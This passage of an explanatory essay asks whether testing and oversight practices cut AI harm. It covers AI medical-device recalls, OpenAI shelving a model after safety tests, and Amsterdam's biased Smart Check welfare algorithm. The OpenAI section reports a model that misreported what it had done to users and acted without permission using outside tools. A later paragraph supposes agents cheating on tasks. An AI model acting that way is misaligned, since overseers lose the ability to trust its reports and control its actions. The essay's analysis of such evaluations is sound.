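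When Ren and colleagues adjusted for the kind of product and many other characteristics, most of the difference disappeared. For a typical combined device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 3.7% chance of a recall within a year if it had a clinical study (plausible range 1.2% to 12.7%) and 4.9% if it did not (1.6% to 16.8%). These ranges are much wider than the difference between the two estimates.

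The adjustment may go too far, though, because it also accounts for problems users and makers reported after the sale. If a faulty device reaches the market because no clinical study was done, the fault may lead first to complaints and then to a recall. Adjusting for the complaints would then remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure, so the effect of clinical studies on recalls could be larger than the adjusted figures suggest.

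Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. A careful company may recall a product over a defect that a careless one ignores, and an early recall can prevent injuries. Knowing that a device was studied also doesn't tell us how good the study was. According to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a reported clinical study, but details of the study design were available for only four of them. Data on patient outcomes would be better, but they are scarce, as the title of *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* indicates. Clinical testing probably keeps some faulty devices off the market, but nobody yet knows how many.

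### Tests of general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models can test a model before release and hold it back if the results are bad. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to offer in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was more capable than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more inclined to carry on with a task without asking permission, at times using outside tools and services even if this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

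This is good evidence that testing can change what a company releases, even when the company has a commercial reason to go ahead. It is much weaker evidence that testing reduces harm, because nobody can observe what would have happened if millions of people had used the model. OpenAI also ran the tests itself and decided what counted as passing. Zeff calls the decision rare among major developers, which could mean that most new models are safe enough to release or that companies seldom act on bad test results.

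Outside testers could at least compare models from different companies on the same tasks. If one AI agent cheated in 1% of runs and another in 50%, the gap would show that frequent cheating is avoidable. Buyers could choose the model with the lower rate without knowing how its maker achieved it.

But the gap would not show which practice, if any, caused it. The two models would probably also differ in size, training data and ability, and a more capable agent may cheat less simply because it can solve more tasks honestly.

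A better test of a practice would compare two otherwise identical models, one trained with the practice and one without. Even then, a lower rate of cheating in a test would mean less harm only if the model behaved similarly in real use and the remaining cases were no more serious.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Smart Check, a welfare system in Amsterdam, is an unusually well-documented example of good practice, with a record that runs from the first plans to live use. The city began designing it in 2019, with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and similar failures in mind, and gave journalists the model, its documentation and summary results. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the figures.

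When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether the application needs an investigation. Investigators can request bank records, summon the applicant and in some cases visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city intended Smart Check to replace the caseworker in deciding which applications to investigate, so that it would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. Officials hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

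The city's developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics of an applicant, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of registered addresses. The developers chose a type of model whose scores people can trace back to these characteristics. They left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal ethnic background.

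Past investigations were questionable training data. Caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, and the city admitted that labelling the results was partly subjective. More than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas in practice caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people.

In 2022 the city tried the model on applications from the previous year. Staff re-examined the flagged cases without any consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The table shows Lighthouse Reports' figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under this first model.

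| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of the group's flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Non-Dutch applicants were 29% worse off by that measure. The third row shows the false positive rate, with a gap of 70% between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants who had given no cause for investigation. Dutch applicants were worse off by the measure in the last row, since a flag against them was more often wrong. Fairness measures generally conflict when groups differ in this way, so the city had to choose one, but the problem looked smaller by the measure it chose than by the false positive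 rate.

The developers then tried to correct the bias by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. Among cases that had deserved an investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to the others, and they did the reverse among cases that had not. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The developers did not try to correct its other biases, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

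The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city also assessed its effects on privacy and human rights. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* describes instructions and training to keep staff from trusting the model too much. Staff would check each flag before starting a full investigation, and another employee would make the final decision.

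The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, did not approve. Its objections led the city to drop age and several other characteristics from the model. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

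### What happened in the pilot

In 2023 the city ran a live pilot of the model on nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding the applications that needed attention. The bias also returned in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. Lighthouse Reports found that it also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, a bias the city had not checked for.

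The model probably flagged too many people because its developers had trained it on data in which over half of the cases deserved an investigation, so its threshold for flagging someone was too low for ordinary applicants. Raising the threshold would have been easy. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. Even a model with no bias would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in six. If it had wrongly flagged 20% of the men and 24.4% of the women, the probability of a gap at least that large without bias would be about one in 30.

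According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not rule out that the system discriminated. He and others wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve and test it. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project instead. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

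Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how Amsterdam followed every piece of advice for building a responsible system, yet the result was still biased and no more effective than the caseworkers. The reweighted model had looked fair on old applications but not on new ones. If a wealthy city with willing officials and years to prepare could not make such a system fair, a less careful organisation has little reason to expect to do so by following a checklist.

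The case can also be read more favourably, as an example of good practice stopping a harmful system. The city limited the trial, decided beforehand what to measure, and ended the project when the results were bad. In Rotterdam, by contrast, officials told Lighthouse Reports that they had never tested whether their model singled out vulnerable groups. The city suspended the model only after journalists had investigated.

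Each reading is right, but about different practices. Reweighting and the tests on old applications did not make the system fair in live use, while the pilot revealed problems that the earlier checks had missed. But the pilot did not stop the system by itself. The managers wanted to continue, and a politician who expected to have to defend the results in public decided to stop it.

Withdrawal seems to be uncommon elsewhere. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, examined 1,060 reported AI incidents and found that only 4% led to a product or feature being discontinued, while 6% mentioned compensation. These percentages are rough because a language model classified the incidents, and it agreed with human coders on 87% of the actions. News reports may also miss quiet withdrawals.

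How much harm Amsterdam avoided is less clear. Stopping the pilot spared people the additional investigations. But when the city tested its own caseworkers for comparison, it found that they too were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that fared worse in the pilot. Stopping the pilot therefore did not remove that bias.

### When good practice makes a bad idea respectable

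Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thinks the safeguards were part of the problem. He acknowledges that Amsterdam used every recommended tool, including a bias test and a human rights assessment, but says it still went ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He thinks a government should not use data about people's past to judge future behaviour that it cannot predict. He also warned that reweighting by nationality could leave smaller groups, such as women with a migration background, exposed without anyone easily noticing.

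On this view, each completed check makes a project look more acceptable without addressing whether it should exist. Amsterdam's experience gives the worry some support. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, learned of Smart Check only in the month its pilot was due to start, after years of development. She felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to decide. In its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and assesses applications better than staff. The entry marks the system as out of use but does not mention that the pilot contradicted these claims.

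Deng and colleagues describe a similar danger, which they call "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and writes documents that satisfy a regulator while barely changing its products. They point to research on American employment law, where courts came to treat a company's procedures as evidence of care even if its practices had not changed. Xiao and colleagues give a newer example from New York City, which requires employers to publish audits of the AI systems they use in hiring but does not require them to correct any bias the audits reveal.

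Defenders of Smart Check reply that rejecting a system also has consequences. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on it, points out that the city went back to a process that had its own biases. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human officials, and notes that nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. Without the project, the city might never have measured that bias. Amsterdam has promised a report on the bias but has postponed it several times.

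This is a strong argument against assuming that cancelling a system makes people safe. It does not show that the city should have kept Smart Check, which was no better than the caseworkers at finding errors and led to more investigations. The city also had options besides the model and the old process. It could have trained its caseworkers, had two of them judge the same application independently, or investigated fewer people. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, says the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory too. She and other advocates wanted the city to address benefits that lag behind the cost of living and the distrust that recipients face.

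De Zwart's objection is therefore most useful at the start of a project, when the people affected can still influence whether it goes ahead. Amsterdam consulted them early, and their advice improved the model, but they had no power to stop the project. A city that takes the objection seriously might still build a learned system, but for a different purpose. De Zwart suggests finding people who are entitled to assistance but have not applied. If such a system made a mistake, someone might receive an unnecessary letter, but nobody would have to hand over their bank records.
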